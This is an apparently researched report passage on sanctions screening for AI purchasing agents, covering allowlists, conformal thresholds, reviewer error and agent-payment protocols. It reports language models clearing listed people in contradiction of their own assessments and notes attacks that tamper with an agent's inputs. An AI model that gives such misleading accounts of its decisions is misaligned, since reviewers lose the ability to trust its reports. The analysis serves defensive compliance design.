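### Approved suppliers and checks at the moment of payment

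A manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers can verify each one before the agent buys anything. It then keeps an allowlist of the parties the agent may pay, with each supplier's registration number, account number, owners and date of verification. The payment tool blocks payments to any account that is not on the list. The tool should compare account numbers exactly, because loose name matching can let through a sanctioned party whose name resembles an approved supplier's.

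The agent may suggest a new supplier, but it should not be able to add one or change an approved supplier's bank details. Under this rule, the agent could not send money for the "Karsova" order to the unapproved Dubai account, even if it were certain. The risk then lies in the approval, since one mistake there would permit every later payment to that supplier.

Allowlists work less well when agents buy data or computing time from sellers they will never use again. Range's *Agentic Payments Compliance*, which argues for automated screening, points out that finance teams cannot evaluate thousands of small payments to parties they have never approved. Range is a vendor with a commercial interest in this argument, but most x402 payments are tiny, which supports the point.

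For those payments, software outside the agent can screen the payee before the money moves. Privy's *Block x402 payments to sanctioned addresses* shows how an app can do this for cryptocurrency. Privy's policy engine compares the destination address with a list of sanctioned addresses before the transaction is signed. An address is an exact string, so transliteration doesn't affect the match. But Privy warns that the list misses newly generated addresses and indirect links to sanctioned parties, and it recommends adding a specialist screening service.

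An outside check on a bank payment has the same problems with names as other screening software, and it also needs its own information about the payee. When the Ohio agent sends "Karsova" and "screening: clear" to the payment agent, a check that screens the name "Karsova" or accepts the "clear" result repeats the mistake. The check should use the account number to look up the verified supplier, then screen that company and its owners. If it cannot identify the supplier or enough of its ownership, it should hold the payment.

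A clean screening result can also go out of date. If the agent approves a payment on Monday, OFAC lists the supplier on Wednesday and the bank sends the money on Friday, Monday's result is no defence. The payment tool can prevent this by checking whether the list has changed since the screening and, if so, screening again. This requires the company to save more than the result itself. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for compliance records, would keep the list version and retrieval time, the ownership analysis, the match confidence and the basis for the decision as part of each sanctions check.

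Rescreening existing suppliers takes little computing time. If a government adds 20 names and the manufacturer has 2,000 suppliers and owners on file, the software compares 40,000 pairs. At the speed that Allen and Hatfield measured for string matching, this takes less than a second. The manufacturer also has to rescreen when a government adds an alias to an old entry or a supplier changes owners. If the manufacturer changes the matching threshold, it has to repeat the whole comparison.

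### Putting a limit on missed matches

All these checks depend on software that misses some listed parties. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, can set the matching threshold to keep the expected miss rate below a chosen target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method works with any underlying model, even one with poorly calibrated scores.

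The company first collects n true matches that it already knows about and runs them through its software. It then picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

```
n/(n + 1) x average loss + B/(n + 1) <= target
```

where the loss measures how bad each error is and B is its largest possible value. For a missed match, the loss is 1 if the software misses the party and 0 if it finds it, so B is 1 and the condition becomes

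```
(misses + 1) / (n + 1) <= target
```

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. If that case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, its chance of being a miss is at most the share of misses among them.

Suppose a company has 99 known matches and wants to miss at most 5 percent. The condition allows four misses, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5 percent. If the five lowest match scores are 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.74, the company sets the threshold at 0.74 and misses the first four. Even with no misses, 99 cases cannot support a target below 1 percent, and a target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 cases.

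In one of the researchers' own tests, the method set a limit of 10 percent on the share of tumour pixels that image software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87 percent, so the threshold was hardly stricter than necessary.

The guarantee holds only if some threshold can meet the target, and none can if candidate selection drops too many true matches. The company should run its known matches through the whole system and count the dropped ones as misses.

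Software with a low average miss rate can also miss many names of a particular kind. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* tested name matching on 1,200 invented customers based on people on the UK and EU lists, with 200 for each of six kinds of name. The software missed 6.9 percent overall. It missed none of the exact names but 31 percent of Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a language model's numerical representations of the names reduced this only to 26 percent. A bank with many Turkish customers would need a separate limit for this group, and enough known matches to calculate it.

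The most important assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the known cases and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, future cases have to resemble past ones. Deliberate evasion breaks this assumption, because a listed party can look for a spelling that the software misses. Even if each spelling had only an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a party that tried ten would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some shifts in the data and to adversarial changes, but a company would have to describe these in advance.

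Few companies have 99 confirmed matches of their own, so most would have to use altered names from the lists, as supervisors do. The limit would then apply to alterations of that kind. An agent that chooses its own searches may have no single threshold to adjust. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action.

### What human reviewers catch

Compliance vendors often say that about 95 percent of the alerts staff review are false. Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026) puts the share at 90 to 95 percent and gives no source. Facctum's *Sanctions Screening Accuracy Report 2026* gives an "estimated range" of 85 to 95 percent. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites "industry estimates" of more than 95 percent, but for money-laundering and trade-surveillance alerts. No original study behind the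 figure appears to exist.

A single figure would mean little anyway, because the share of alerts that are false depends mostly on how rare listed parties are. Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of them listed, and its software finds nine. If the software also raises an alert for 1 percent of innocent customers, 99.9 percent of its alerts are false. If it does so for only 1 in 10,000, 92 percent are still false. According to the FCA's figures, most firms had found no true match among their customers in years, so as far as they knew, every customer alert they had reviewed in that time was false.

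Davies estimates that each alert takes 5 to 20 minutes. A team that receives 100 a day would spend about 40 to 165 hours a week on them, which is full-time work for one to four people.

No published study appears to have measured how often sanctions reviewers dismiss true matches, but research on other tasks suggests they may do so more often when true matches are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. True matches usually make up less than 1 percent of the cases sanctions reviewers see.

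Reviewers may also rely too much on a machine's recommendation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers a computer aid for a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report a problem, they missed the problem more often than volunteers without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained compliance staff may do better, but an agent that sends them a well-written reason for clearing each supplier also tempts them to rely on it too much.

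A model's reason can even be right when its decision is wrong. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* had three open models apply a bank's written policy to the alerts. Excluding 21 faulty test cases, the models cleared 1.6 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who had triggered an alert. One model cleared 24 of these people, and in 17 of those cases its own assessment of the name and date meant that it should have passed the alert to an investigator. A person who read only the assessment would have agreed with it, but a simple program could have caught the contradiction between the assessment and the decision.

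Of the other two models, one treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this, and the other often treated names as different because of typing errors or changes in word order. A fixed rule that compared only the dates cleared no listed person, but it sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, while the models sent 0.6 to 16.9. The study therefore suggests letting ordinary software compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but it did not test this combination.

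It also recommends that people review a sample of the alerts that a model has cleared, since any missed matches are among them. But if a model clears 9,900 alerts and one is a true match, a person who rereads a random 500 has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. Planting known matches in the queue, as supervisors do, would be much faster and would give reviewers matches to find.

From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks and other firms it covers use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. A firm may struggle to show that it meets this standard if a model clears most alerts and nobody reviews them.

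### What "know your agent" schemes verify

Since 2025, payment companies have developed the "know your agent" schemes mentioned earlier, which check the agent that pays. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps online shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request cryptographically and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The signed information can include Visa's "agent intent", which indicates that a trusted agent is visiting to look at or buy a product, and data that helps the merchant recognise the customer. The protocol does not give the agent a matching check on the merchant.

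Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in 2025, is designed mainly to prove what the user authorised. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user first signs a mandate that sets limits on the purchase. The merchant signs the checkout, which describes the order, and the agent signs a payment mandate tied to that exact checkout. The merchant and the payment companies then verify the signatures and limits.

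These steps make it hard to alter an order after signing or to use a payment approval for a different order. The merchant's signature shows who produced the checkout, but the verification rules don't require a sanctions check or proof of the merchant's legal identity. If the Ohio agent chose the Dubai Karsova, that company could sign a checkout for 200 bearings and every signature would be valid.

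Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures do not ensure that a payment reflects the user's intent if someone has tampered with the information the agent used beforehand. They tested this on a system they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The signature would be equally valid if the agent had made an honest mistake about the supplier.

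AP2 does offer one limit on the payee. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, the user's mandate can list allowed payees, along with a budget and dates. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that the specification leaves payee limits unenforced, although the published rules tell payment companies to check every limit in the mandate. A company should test this feature before relying on it. PayPal says that AP2 currently also depends on curated lists of trusted participants and will later use methods such as proof of domain ownership. Such proof shows who controls a website but would not reveal a sanctioned owner.

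| Scheme | Check on the paying side | Check on the payee |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent's signature | None |
| AP2 version 0.2 | User's authorisation and limits | Merchant's signature; allowed payees, if the user lists them |
| Privy's address check | None for sanctions | Whether the address is on a sanctions list |

AP2 does not change the sanctions duties that banks and card networks have when they process these payments. But the Ohio manufacturer cannot treat a successful agent check as a sanctions screening result.

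Companies are already testing these schemes on business payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which Visa's protocol authenticates agents that pay approved invoices between two companies' platforms. In another pilot, a Hyundai Card agent managed the company's euro balance at J.P. Morgan. The bank's system verified the agent's identity and authority, checked each request against limits that Hyundai Card had signed, and then carried it out, sent it to a person or refused it. Daly considers both pilots far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own.

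Many companies cannot yet identify even their own agents reliably. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys. They found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. They also point out that verifying what an agent is with a credential cannot guarantee how it will behave.

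AP2 lets developers define new types of limit if they specify the data each one needs and how to evaluate it. A new limit could require a recent screening result for the payee's registration number, account and owners, and payment companies would refuse any mandate without that result. No published version of AP2 appears to include such a limit.
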